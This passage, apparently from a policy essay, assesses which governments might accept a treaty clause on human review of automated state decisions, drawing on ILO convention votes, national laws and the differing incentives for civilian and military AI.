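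The vote on the ILO's platform work convention suggests which states could agree to the clause. Governments as different as those of China, Japan and South Africa accepted the convention's requirement that humans be involved in reviews. The EU could probably accept most of the clause, since its law already goes further in places. Britain abstained on the convention, but its law already provides for human review on request. China's law lets people refuse some solely automated decisions, so China might accept the review, though probably not independent testing of government systems. Brazil could agree more easily if its AI bill became law, because its current law lets one machine review another.

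The United States voted against the ILO convention and reportedly opposed binding language on human involvement in the Council of Europe's treaty. It might have little trouble with the part on detention, which resembles what some of its courts already require, but it objects to binding rules in general. Many developing countries would want money and technical help first, since a right to human review is of little use if an office has too few staff to provide it.

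States also have less reason to bargain over civilian decisions than over weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that countries might insist that their adversaries keep human control of military systems, because that makes everyone safer. France gains no comparable safety if a Brazilian welfare office employs more caseworkers. A clause on civilian decisions would therefore depend on governments being willing to limit themselves, as most human rights law does.

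Governments would find it easiest to promise that human judges will decide on detention, because most have already done so. The duty to publish error rates would help claimants most, but it would probably also deter the most governments from signing the treaty, since it would give every government's domestic critics evidence they now lack.
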